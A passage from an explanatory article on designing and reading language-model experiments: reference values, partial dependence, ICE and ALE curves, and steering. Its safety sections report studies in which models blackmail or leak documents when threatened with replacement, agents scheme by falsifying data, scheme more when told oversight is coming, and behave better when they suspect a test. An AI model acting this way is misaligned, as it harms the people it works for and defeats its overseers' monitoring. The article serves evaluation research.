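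The "no conflict" condition changed several things at once. The experimenters removed the goal instruction from the system prompt, along with any suggestion that the company's priorities differed from the model's. If there was a threat of replacement, they also changed the description of the new model from one with opposite goals to one that had exactly the same priorities and performed better.

The 80-point difference for GPT-4.1 could therefore come from having an explicit goal at all, from the disagreement with the company, or from the successor's goals. The switch labelled "conflict" also changes the threat slightly. Replacement endangers Alex in both conditions, but with a conflict it also endangers the goal Alex was told to pursue. Part of any interaction between threat and conflict may come from this difference in wording. The experimenters probably couldn't have avoided it entirely,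 because a successor with opposite goals makes little sense in a story that never mentions goals.

Some of these changes can be separated. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a public version of the test, has a "swap" setting that gives the model the company's new goal instead of the old one. This keeps a goal instruction in the prompt but should remove the conflict. According to the documentation, the parameters interact in somewhat subtle ways that are best understood by reading the code. Anthropic also tried the reverse, removing the goal instruction and only hinting at an unnamed difference in philosophy. When this was combined with the threat, Opus 4 leaked documents. An explicit goal is therefore not necessary for Opus 4 to leak documents, though it might still be necessary for GPT-4.1 to blackmail.

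Choosing what counts as "present" needs the same care. Anthropic tested Opus 4 in the leaking scenario with eight goals that each conflicted with the company's, without any threat. The leak rate was 84% when the goal was individual autonomy, 57% for American interests and 2% for putting ethical principles first. A tester who had used only the last goal might have concluded that goal conflicts have little effect on leaking.

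Even text that looks neutral can shift the reference considerably. In another experiment, Anthropic added a notice that Opus 4 was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, with an instruction to consider which before acting. Over 500 runs, the model decided that the situation was real in 21.4% and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It decided that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It reached no decision in the other 13.8%. Even if it had blackmailed in every undecided run, the overall rate would have been only 30%, compared with at least 86% when the prompt contained the threat and no notice. The notice favoured neither answer, but it apparently led the model to consider a possibility it otherwise ignored.

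The grader is another fixed input. In ten runs of the leaking scenario with a conflict and no threat, Inspect Evals scored Opus 4 as harmful every time, whereas the original study found a rate of 57%. If the true rate were 57%, ten out of ten would happen about 0.4% of the time, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone. One possible reason is that the two tests used different grading models. Sonnet 3.7's blackmail rate also differed, at 30% in ten runs against the original 65%, but chance could more easily explain that difference.

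### When one change carries others with it

The situation can change even when every other word of a prompt is kept fixed, because a model makes assumptions about whatever the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated this by asking GPT-4o mini to play a customer deciding whether to buy each of 40 grocery products. They varied the price from zero to twice the regular price and changed nothing else in the prompt.

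They first asked the model to fill in some unstated facts. When the price was higher, the model also supplied higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. This is sensible if the price is a clue about the shop, but it means the slice didn't hold these other inputs constant. The resulting demand curve rose and then fell as the price increased. About 1,000 people who answered similar questions gave an ordinary curve, with fewer purchases at higher prices.

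Stating the missing facts caused a new problem. When Gui and Toubia fixed the competitor's price in a test with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought whenever Coca-Cola's price was no higher than the competitor's and refused otherwise. Real shoppers often don't know the competitor's price, and mentioning it had made it far too important. In a separate test, the researchers increased the number of variables describing the customers from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse.

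Telling the model about the experiment, including that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range, worked better. It reduced the prediction error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But this approach isn't much use for a blackmail test, because telling a model that the experimenters chose the threat of replacement at random also reveals that the situation is an experiment. Sonnet 4's behaviour in the audit study shows how large an effect that can have.

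*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) takes a more relaxed view. In its example of a simulated hiring decision, the wages that applicants ask for may change what the model assumes the normal wage to be. The paper argues that human subjects fill in missing information in the same way, and that this is a problem of external validity: the experiment does measure the effect of the change, but the effect may differ in a setting where the change has different implications.

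Which view is right, and therefore whether a control is neutral, depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose an email assistant's inbox mentions that the company is replacing it. If the tester wants to predict how the assistant will behave in that situation, whatever the model infers from the mention is part of the answer, because a deployed model would infer it too. If the tester wants to know whether the model values its own survival, the same inferences are a confound, because they can change its behaviour for other reasons.

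Sometimes the tester changes two inputs together. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study of cultural psychology that used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese people and English prompts to simulate Americans. Any difference in the answers could have come from the language or from the stated nationality. A tester can fix this simply by also using Chinese prompts to simulate Americans and English prompts to simulate Chinese people.

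### When removing a tool lowers the rate and removing all of them restores it

The choice of reference values matters at least as much for agents, which have more settings than chatbots. Hopman and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the agent's users or developers want. They built four realistic scenarios in which an agent had an opportunity to scheme, and varied the model, the prompt, the tools and the incentives.

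In the default set-up, the models schemed in close to 0% of runs, even with the incentives at their strongest. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed in 3% of runs in a setting where the agent analyses a budget and discovers that deleting the agent itself would be the most cost-effective choice. Most slices from this reference point would have been flat because there was so little scheming to reduce.

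The experimenters therefore changed the reference condition by adding a passage that encouraged the agent to be persistent and goal-directed, taken from the system prompt of Comet, an AI web browser. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%, and they measured the effects of the other factors against this new baseline.

Removing only the file-editing tool cut the agent's scheming rate from 59% to single digits, but when the experimenters removed all the tools, the rate went back up to 63%. The agent needed the file-editing tool for most of its scheming only while it had the other tools, so the drop can't be explained simply by the agent needing that tool to falsify the data. It would be wrong to say either that tools increase this agent's scheming or that they reduce it. Other models responded differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 schemed less with tools than without.

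The incentives behaved more like the two factors in the Gemma table. Removing the threat of deletion lowered the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Separately, making the agent's analysis one input among many, instead of the deciding one, lowered it from 59% to 7%. Those drops are 56 and 52 points, but setting all the incentives to low lowered the rate by only 58 points, because the scheming depended on several conditions at once.

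Oversight had the least intuitive effect. Under some combinations of the other factors, the scheming rate rose when the user said "I'll read the spreadsheet later", though one would expect this to make an agent more careful. Judging by the agent's written reasoning, the announcement seems to have reminded it that it could edit the spreadsheet first.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) found something similar with 400 scenarios and five agents. Several closed models schemed more when told that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. In both studies, a single slice for oversight would have hidden this effect if the other inputs had been held at values where oversight deterred scheming.

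### Kinds of reference value

There is no correct reference for every purpose, but there are a handful of common choices, and each suits a different question.

**Holding every other input absent** is the natural choice for testing whether one input is enough to produce a behaviour. A positive result is easy to interpret, because if adding a threat to an otherwise uneventful inbox leads to blackmail, the threat caused it. A flat slice is much less informative, as Gemma's results show.

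How the tester collected the scenarios also matters. Ruan and colleagues report that agents schemed to a non-trivial extent in their scenarios even with every factor switched off, which seems to contradict the near-zero baseline of Hopman and colleagues. One likely reason is how Ruan and colleagues selected scenarios for the benchmark. They ran candidates with a long-term goal and a light hint in the prompt, and kept only those in which at least one of four models schemed. These scenarios still offer an unusually good opportunity to scheme after the goal and the hint are switched off, so they aren't a neutral sample.

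**Ordinary deployment.** A developer adding a line to a product's system prompt wants to know what the line will do in that product, so the best reference is the product's real prompt, tools and settings. The slice is useful even if its results don't hold elsewhere.

Choosing "ordinary" values is difficult because ordinary deployments differ from one another. Hopman and colleagues tested passages from the prompts of several commercial products. Most left the scheming rate near its baseline, but the passage from Comet raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%. Products also change, and *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that a provider may update a model mid-study, so that researchers compare two different systems as if they were one.

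A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in an excerpt quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a similar real situation.

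It makes sense to test a safeguard in the **worst case**, with the other inputs set to the values most likely to make it fail. With both the threat and the goal conflict present, Anthropic added direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate from 96% to 75%, so the instructions helped but were not enough on their own. If Anthropic had tested them only in the "neither" condition, where Opus 4 did not blackmail anyone, they would have appeared to have no effect on blackmail.

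A worst case is only the worst that somebody has found, and the worst case for one model can be mild for another. Anthropic revised the 2025 scenarios repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, and did not search for scenarios that would be especially bad for other developers' models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that a model may have a low rate of misbehaviour in a newer set of scenarios just because they didn't find the most effective version for it.

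Choosing the worst-looking set-up also inflates its measured rate. Suppose a tester tries 20 set-ups that all have a true rate of 10%, and runs each one 20 times. More than half the time, the worst-looking set-up will show a rate of 25% or higher. If the tester then reuses those runs as the baseline of a slice, almost any change will look like an improvement. Using fresh runs of the chosen set-up as the baseline removes this bias.

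A score of zero at a well-known worst case is also weaker evidence of good behaviour than a zero at a new one, because the model may have been trained on similar prompts. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but also that training on prompts very similar to the test can cut a model's blackmail rate without improving its behaviour in a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero with this kind of training, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from those in its training. Anthropic has since moved to broader training, and the newer models do better on the wider assessments too.

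**The average of the data.** Analysts often hold each of the other numerical inputs at its mean. This is easy to automate and avoids an argument about which case is typical, but the resulting point may not resemble any real case. Prompts have no mean, so the nearest equivalent is to give each factor its most common value. That combination can be rare. If ten independent factors each take their most common value in 70% of deployments, only about 3% of deployments have all ten. A slice through this point describes the other 97% only to the extent that the factors don't interact.

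A tester can draw a random sample of real deployments and run a slice through each, rather than having to justify a single reference. This is the best way to find out how often a factor matters. With a large enough sample, the separate slices will show if a passage in the prompt does nothing in most deployments but causes trouble in a few. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing a problem that affects 5% of deployments. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes at least 59 deployments.

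Each of those slices needs enough runs to be readable, so the total number of runs rises quickly, and the sample has to come from the deployments that the tester cares about. The 400 scenarios of *SchemeArena* offer far more variety than a single blackmail story, but some model had already schemed in each of them, so the average effect across them can't be read as the average effect across the jobs that people give to agents.

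## Averaging over the other inputs instead of fixing them

Running a slice through each of 200 sampled deployments produces 200 curves, more than most readers want to look at, so testers usually average them. The average is called a partial dependence curve. With it, the tester doesn't have to justify one set of reference values, but curves that slope in opposite directions cancel out.

### Partial dependence and ICE curves

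Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed the partial dependence curve as a way to see how a fitted statistical model uses one of its inputs. Suppose a data set has n cases, and let c_i stand for the values of all the other inputs in case i. To get the height of the curve at t, the analyst sets factor j to t in every case, leaves everything else alone, runs the model on all n altered cases and averages the outputs:

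PD_j(t) = (1/n) [f(t, c_1) + f(t, c_2) + … + f(t, c_n)].

The analyst then repeats this for each value of t on the grid. The result estimates the expected value of f(t, C), where C is a random draw of the other inputs from the population that supplied the cases. If the inputs are independent, subtracting the overall mean gives the main effect from functional ANOVA.

Each term in the sum, f(t, c_i), is a curve in t that shows what the model would do in case i if only factor j changed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) named it the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. It is a slice whose reference values come from one real case, and the partial dependence curve is the mean of all the ICE curves.

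For a language model, estimating the average takes far fewer runs than estimating the individual ICE curves. Suppose a tester has 200 scenarios and wants to know the effect of a warning in the system prompt. Running each scenario once with the warning and once without takes 400 runs, and the standard error of each average rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. But each ICE curve then has only one yes-or-no result at each end, which shows almost nothing about that scenario. Even ten runs at each end, or 4,000 in total, leave a standard error of up to 16 points on each individual rate. A tester with a limited number of runs can therefore easily get a precise average without learning how much the scenarios differ.

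### Cancellation

If f = ab, as before, and b is +1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half, the ICE curves for a are straight lines, half with slope +1 and half with slope −1. The outputs average to zero at every value of a, so the partial dependence curve is flat even though changing a changes the output in every case. The main effect in the earlier reversal example was zero for the same reason.

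This example also shows the limits of a well-known guarantee. Friedman points out that partial dependence completely describes how f varies with an input if f is a sum, g(a) + h(b), or a product, g(a)h(b). For a product, though, the partial dependence curve for a is g(a) multiplied by the average of h(b), so it has the right shape only up to that constant. For the function ab, the constant is zero, so the curve is flat. If b were −1 in most cases, the curve would slope the wrong way for the rest. This problem can't arise when factors multiply a rate of bad behaviour, because rates are never negative.

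Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate cancellation with a fitted model. They generated 1,000 data points from

Y = 0.2·X_1 − 5·X_2 + 10·X_2·[X_3 ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if X_3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and all three inputs vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for X_2 is therefore +5 when X_3 is at least zero and −5 when it is negative. They then trained a standard machine-learning model (gradient-boosted trees) on the data. Its partial dependence curve for X_2 was close to flat, while its ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling.

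The curve for X_3 was also close to flat, because the jump at X_3 = 0 is upwards when X_2 is positive and downwards when it is negative. In the underlying function, X_1 is the only input whose partial dependence curve has any slope. Ranking the inputs by their curves would therefore put X_1 first, even though X_1 can move the output by only 0.4 over its whole range and X_2 can move it by 10.

Something similar can happen with real data. Goldstein and colleagues used records from a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They fitted a model to predict each patient's depression score after 15 weeks, then switched each patient's treatment in the model. On average, the switch made no difference, but the predicted change for individual patients ranged from about −3 to +3 points, which they call highly clinically significant.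 The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried patients. The average alone would have given a doctor no reason to look for these differences. However, they are a model's predictions from a small trial, so they are weak evidence about how to treat anyone.

### English and Norwegian prompts

The same problem occurs in tests of language models. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life. They asked each question in English and in Norwegian, and requested answers in each language. The table gives the mean answer length in words, and its bottom row averages over the two prompt languages.

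| | English answer | Norwegian answer | English minus Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 428 | 204 | +224 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268 | 345 | −76 |
| Average | 348 | 274 | +74 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence curve for the answer language. On average, English answers are about 74 words longer, but the difference is three times as large with English prompts, and with Norwegian prompts English answers are shorter.

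Averaging over the answer languages hides almost all of the prompt language's effect. Answers average 316 words for English prompts and 306 for Norwegian prompts, so the curve is nearly flat. But changing the prompt from English to Norwegian shortens English answers by 160 words and lengthens Norwegian answers by 141.

The 74-word figure also depends on giving the two prompt languages equal weight. For a service that gets three quarters of its prompts in Norwegian, the difference would be about zero. The mix of cases that the tester averages over therefore acts something like a set of reference values for a partial dependence curve.

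The cause of the reversal is less clear. The prompt included an instruction such as "answer in Norwegian" only when the two languages differed, so the interaction between the languages can't be separated from the effect of the instruction, as Nguyen and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the instruction shortened answers by 150 words, it would produce the whole interaction by itself. Adding an explicit instruction to all four prompts would separate the two effects.

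The reversal probably doesn't come from how the experimenters measured length. Norwegian takes more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per word, so counting tokens makes Norwegian answers look longer. For English prompts, English answers are still longer than Norwegian ones, at 614 tokens against 460. Where Norwegian answers were already longer in words, counting tokens would widen the gap. The experimenters also capped the length of answers, and 58 of the 110 answers that seem to stop mid-sentence were Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts, so the reversal would probably have been larger without the cap.

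The +224 is an average over models. English answers to English prompts were 385 words longer than Norwegian ones for GPT-4o, but only 45 words longer for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### When the average has the right direction but the wrong shape

An average can mislead even if every ICE curve slopes the same way. Suppose a tester varies the stated chance of an audit in each of ten scenarios, and the model always misbehaves until that chance passes a threshold. The threshold is 5% in the first scenario, 15% in the second and so on up to 95% in the tenth. Every ICE curve drops suddenly from 100% misbehaviour to 0%, but the average declines steadily in ten steps of 10 points.

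Raising the stated chance from 40% to 50% would stop the misbehaviour in one scenario and change nothing in the other nine. The average would show only a small drop, which a reader could mistake for a small drop in every scenario. It is therefore a poor guide to how high to set the number for a developer who runs only one of those scenarios.

The same flattening happens with less abrupt curves. If the ICE curves are S-shaped, with the same steepness but different midpoints, they are parallel in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. The average of the rates is still less steep at its steepest point than any individual curve.

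### Centred and derivative ICE curves

ICE curves often start at such different heights that differences in their slopes are hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues fix this by choosing a base value t_0, usually the lowest or highest on the grid, and subtracting each curve's height at that point:

f(t, c_i) − f(t_0, c_i).

These centred curves are all zero at t_0. If factor j doesn't interact with any other input, the curves coincide everywhere, so any spread between them comes from interactions. When a factor is either present or absent, each centred curve reduces to one number, the factor's effect in that case, and a histogram of those numbers is easier to read than a plot of the curves.

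In one example, a model predicts the median house price in districts of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the houses is largely flat, with a slight decline. The centred curves for individual districts rise for some districts and fall for others, and the differences between them reach about 14% of the range of prices.

A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead of its height. Without interactions, all the curves have the same slope at each t, so the plot shows a single line. If there are interactions, the spread of the slopes at each t shows where they occur. In the Boston model, age makes almost no difference to any district's prediction until it reaches about 60. Above that, the slopes are positive for some districts and negative for others. In the simulated example, the slopes differ between curves only where X_3 is within about 0.025 of zero, which is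 where the jump is.

The spread of the centred curves also determines how many cases an average needs. Heiss, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, prove that if an input has no interactions in the model, the choice of cases adds no error to the centred partial dependence curve, so one case gives the same curve as a thousand. Otherwise, the variance from sampling cases is the variance of the centred ICE curves divided by the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

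With a language model, random variation between runs adds to this spread and can look like interaction. Suppose a factor has no effect in any scenario, and the rate of some behaviour is 50% throughout. With ten runs per scenario at each end of the factor's range, the measured effects would typically fall between about −44 and +44 percentage points. Before treating the spread as evidence of interaction, a tester should compare it with the spread expected from chance alone.

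Goldstein and colleagues use a visual version of this check for fitted models. They generate 19 plots from data in which the input has no interactions, hide the real plot among them and ask a viewer to pick the odd one out. If there were no interaction, the viewer would have a one in 20 chance of choosing the real plot. The researchers judged the real plot for the depression trial clearly identifiable. The real plot for a model of wine quality was much harder to pick out.

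### What ICE curves still hide

Non-parallel curves show that factor j interacts with another input, but not which one. In the simulated example, the ICE plot for X_2 has one group of rising curves and one of falling curves, but it doesn't show that X_3 is the input that separates them.

The simplest way to investigate is to colour the curves by a second input. When Goldstein and colleagues did this for the Boston houses, the curves mostly rose with age in districts with more rooms per home and fell in districts with fewer. The plot of the depression trial also uses colour to show the difference between married and unmarried patients.

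Colouring the curves tests one input at a time, and that input may seem to explain their differences only because it is correlated with another. For example, homes with more rooms tend to be in richer areas, and the model might be responding to the area's wealth. This problem is worse with hand-written scenarios for language models, which differ in tone, length, setting and many other ways that nobody recorded. If a warning works in 150 scenarios and backfires in 50, sorting the curves can suggest a reason, but the tester has to edit that feature of the scenarios and run them again to confirm it. Regional plots, which group cases with similar curves, can at least automate the search for possible explanations.

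### Combinations that never occur

Setting factor j to t in every case can create unrealistic cases. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from living area and number of rooms. To find the partial dependence at 30 square metres, the analyst sets the area of every house to 30 square metres, even those with ten rooms. These unrealistic houses count as much as any others in the average.

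This creates two problems, which Grömping (2020) distinguishes in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*. Some combinations make no sense, such as a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall. Others are possible but missing from the training data, and a fitted model may predict poorly for them. Grömping considers the second problem more important because flexible models extrapolate poorly.

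Marking each case's real value of factor j on its ICE curve helps show where a model is extrapolating. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicts the quality of white wine. As pH increased, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose. No real wine of this kind had a pH in the range where the prediction rose, so the rise was an extrapolation, probably carried over from high-alcohol wines.

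The second problem mostly disappears when studying a language model's own behaviour, because f is then the language model itself rather than an approximation fitted to limited data. Its response to an odd prompt is therefore real behaviour. The first problem remains, because averaging can give a lot of weight to set-ups that nobody uses.

Suppose half of an agent's deployments include a payment tool. A person must approve the agent's actions in 90% of the deployments with the tool and in 10% of those without it. The agent causes harm in 41% of runs when it has the tool and needs no approval, and in 1% of runs otherwise. Half of all deployments require approval, so the partial dependence curve rises from 1% without the tool to 21% with it.

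That 20-point effect is the average of a 4-point effect and a 36-point effect. In the deployments that have the tool, removing it would lower the rate of harm from 5% to 1%. In those that lack it, adding it without changing the approval rules would raise the rate from 1% to 37%. A developer deciding whether to withdraw the tool needs the first comparison, and one deciding whether to switch it on for everybody needs the second.

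Whether to include unusual combinations of inputs in the average depends on the question. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that these combinations can mislead an analyst who wants to know how a model behaves on realistic data, but accept that including them can be the right choice for studying its behaviour outside that data. In a safety test, a rare combination might be the one an attacker would choose.

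### Averaging only over similar cases

An obvious way to avoid strange combinations is to average, at each t, only over cases whose real value of factor j is close to t. For 30 square metres, the analyst would average the predictions for houses of 28 to 32 square metres. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) calls a plot of this conditional average an M plot.

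The conditional average has a worse flaw than the one it removes. Small houses have fewer rooms, so the curve combines the effect of area with the effect of rooms. Even if the model priced houses only by their number of rooms, the conditional average would still rise with area. Friedman had already made this objection in 2001, noting that even when the true effect is purely additive, the conditional average generally does not recover it unless the inputs are independent.

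People who study chat logs routinely compute conditional averages, often without realising it. For example, when they compare the rate of harm in deployments with and without a tool, the difference combines the effect of the tool with the effects of everything that tends to come with it.

### How ALE curves work

Apley designed the accumulated local effects curve, or ALE curve, to avoid both problems. Like the conditional average, it uses only cases near each value of t. But it averages changes in the output, where the conditional average uses the output itself, so a steady difference between large and small houses drops out. The calculation has four steps:

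1. Divide the range of factor j into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For every case in an interval, run the model with factor j at the upper end of the interval and again at the lower end, keeping the case's own values for everything else. Subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

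For houses of about 30 square metres, step 2 might compare the predicted prices at 29 and 31 square metres. No house changes size by more than the width of its interval.

For example, suppose f = ab, where a is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and b is −1 when a is negative and +1 when a is positive. If we divide the range of a into four intervals of width 0.5, every case in the two left intervals has b = −1, so raising a by 0.5 changes the output by −0.5. In the two right intervals, b = +1 and the change is +0.5. Adding up these changes, starting from 0 at a = −1, gives 0, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. This curve is a V with its lowest point at a = 0, and shifting it up by 0.5 gives it a mean of zero.

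The partial dependence curve for the same function is flat, because each value of b occurs in half of the cases and the calculation ignores the link between a and b. The V is arguably more informative, since it gives the correct slope for the cases that actually exist at each point. But no individual case follows the V, because every ICE curve is a straight line when b is fixed. The curve for a case that starts at a = −1 would fall all the way to a = 1. For this reason, *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* warns against reading the curve as what would happen to one case as the input changes. When inputs are strongly correlated, only the slope within each interval has a clear meaning.

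ALE curves also have the cancellation problem. If b is +1 or −1 at random, each interval contains both kinds of case, their differences average to zero, and the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. ALE has no equivalent of ICE curves to reveal this, because each interval contains different cases. An analyst can look at the spread of the differences within an interval but can't follow a case from one interval to the next. ALE estimates also need more data, and Heiss and colleagues found them particularly sensitive to sample size.

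### Three averages of the same function

Grömping compares the three methods on a function with a known interaction,

f = 200 + x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + 0.1·x_1·x_2,

where x_1 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x_2 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. For any one case, the true slope for x_2 is −0.5 + 0.1·x_1, which is 0.5 for a case with the average x_1. The table shows the slope of each curve for x_2 at the values 40, 50 and 60, calculated from her formulas.

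| Correlation of x_1 and x_2 | Partial dependence | Conditional average | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.94, −1.66, −2.38 | 0.86, 0.50, 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.94, 2.66, 3.38 | 0.14, 0.50, 0.86 |

The conditional average badly misrepresents the model. At x_2 = 50, the average's slope is −1.66 or 2.66 depending on how the inputs are correlated, although the model is the same in every row.

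Grömping and Apley disagree about the last column. When the correlation is 0.9, cases with x_2 near 60 have an average x_1 of about 13.6, so their average slope is 0.86, as the ALE curve shows. Apley thinks it is reasonable for the main effect to include an interaction with a correlated input. Grömping objects that the curve bends although every case follows a straight line, and that ALE curves therefore have the same flaw for slopes that conditional averages have for the output. Both descriptions are correct. The ALE curve is suitable for studying small changes to existing cases, but Grömping's objection matters to anyone who wants a curve that depends only on the model and the typical values of the other inputs.

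The middle row is enough for most tests of language models. If the tester sets the factors independently of one another, all three curves have the same slope everywhere, and partial dependence is the easiest to explain. For a factor that is either present or absent, the ALE calculation has a single interval containing every case, so it gives the same effect as partial dependence even when the factors are correlated. ALE also requires a factor's values to have an order, which different wordings of a question don't have. ALE curves are most likely to be useful for graded inputs in records of real use, such as the length of a conversation.

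### Making a harmful model look harmless

Because partial dependence relies on artificial cases, someone who controls the model can manipulate the curve without changing much of what the model does in practice. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) demonstrate this with ordinary predictive models in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*. They add a component that separates realistic cases from unrealistic ones. The altered model returns the original prediction for realistic cases and, for unrealistic ones, whatever value brings the average to the height the manipulator wants.

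They applied this to a model of French car insurance claims and made its curves for the driver's age and the car's value roughly flat. They did the same for age and race in a model that predicts whether offenders in Florida will reoffend. In both cases, the altered model kept nearly all of the original predictions for real people, including any discrimination in them.

The method works even without strong correlations. In a simulation with six inputs and a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair, it flattened the curve of an input that mattered and gave a steep slope to the curve of an input that had no effect. The altered model kept about 92% of the original predictions on data held back from training.

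Plotting every ICE curve can expose the manipulation, because the values that correct the average tend to be extreme. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves revealed much less, and Xin and colleagues caution that a more careful manipulator might hide the signs in the full plot too. They advise against using partial dependence to show that a model treats people fairly, especially when the company producing the plot has an interest in the result.

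A language model might produce a similar effect even if no one altered it to do so. If it behaves better when a prompt looks artificial, and the averaging generates many artificial-looking prompts, the average will be better than the model's behaviour in real use. Testers can check for this by averaging the unedited cases separately.

### When the average is a fair summary

Critics sometimes fault partial dependence for not showing whether an input is informative by itself, which it isn't designed to do. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a model with two inputs. The first is a useful signal plus interference, and the second is the interference alone. The best model subtracts the second input from the first, so the partial dependence curve for the second input slopes downwards, even though that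 input by itself contains no information about the signal.

Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure because they define an important input as one statistically related to the thing being predicted. But increasing the second input does lower the model's output, so the curve describes the model correctly, which is enough for a safety test.

Grömping defends partial dependence on similar grounds. Of the three averages, she finds only this one conceptually convincing, because the quantity it estimates doesn't change with the correlations between inputs. But she warns that it can still be badly distorted if a fitted model extrapolates poorly. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* instead recommends ALE as a rule of thumb, on the grounds that inputs in real data are usually correlated.

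Neither choice matters much if the ICE curves are parallel. Each one is then the partial dependence curve shifted up or down, so the average shows the factor's exact effect in every case, and the mix of cases changes only the height of the average curve. If the curves all slope in the same direction but are not parallel, the average slopes that way too, but it may show the wrong size or shape of effect for any particular case.

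When some curves rise and others fall, the average describes only the overall result of changing the factor in every case at once. A company that has to give all its customers the same system prompt might want that number, but it should also find out which customers the change would harm. Friedman suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen cases next to the average to see how much they vary. With a language model this takes extra runs, but even ten scenarios with 100 runs at each end would usually reveal a split as large as the one between the English and Norwegian prompts.

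## Slices through a model's internals: steering and ablation

In the tests described so far, the plotted factor was usually outside the model, such as a sentence in the prompt or a tool. Researchers who have a model's weights can also vary quantities inside it. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and every layer of the network updates that list. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the activation. Ablation replaces the output of one component with another value. The component might be a neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one token to another.

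Steering and ablation both produce slices. The plotted factor is the steering strength or the component's value, and the reference values include the prompt, the layer and the state of every other component. A steering curve can therefore change shape when the prompt changes, and an ablation can have a different effect when another component is already missing.

### From a steering vector to a slope

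To make a steering vector, researchers often run the model on two sets of texts that differ in some concept, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. They then add the vector v to the activation h at some layer, giving h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction. They score the model's behaviour at several values of α and plot the results.

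In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 models and five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They built each vector by contrasting about 200 short scenarios on one concern with scenarios on the other concerns or on social conventions. The steered models then answered a moral questionnaire on a five-point scale.

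Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so the same α can be a strong push in one and a weak push in another. Yu and colleagues therefore divided the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer. They call this ratio ρ and tested seven values from −0.2 to 0.2. To summarise each curve as one number, they subtracted the score at ρ = 0 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the predicted change in the score per unit of ρ. For example, a slope of 1.42 means steering at ρ = 0.2 raises the average answer by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale.

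For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the line had an R² of at least 0.90, meaning that it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores. But Yu and colleagues tried every layer and chose the one with the steepest slope among those that met this threshold. The result therefore shows that 68 combinations had at least one such layer, but it is little evidence of linearity in a typical layer.

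An R² of 0.90 on seven points is also consistent with a noticeable bend. On this grid, a response three times as steep for positive strengths as for negative ones would have an R² of 0.92. The range was narrow, and most smooth curves look nearly straight over a short enough range. It was kept narrow because at ρ = ±0.4, several models lost more than four percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

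The slope also depends on instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 for Mistral 7B, but reduced it by a factor of roughly two to four in all four Qwen models. A slope measured on one model therefore poorly predicts the slope of another, even when both are versions of the same model.

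### Curves that turn back

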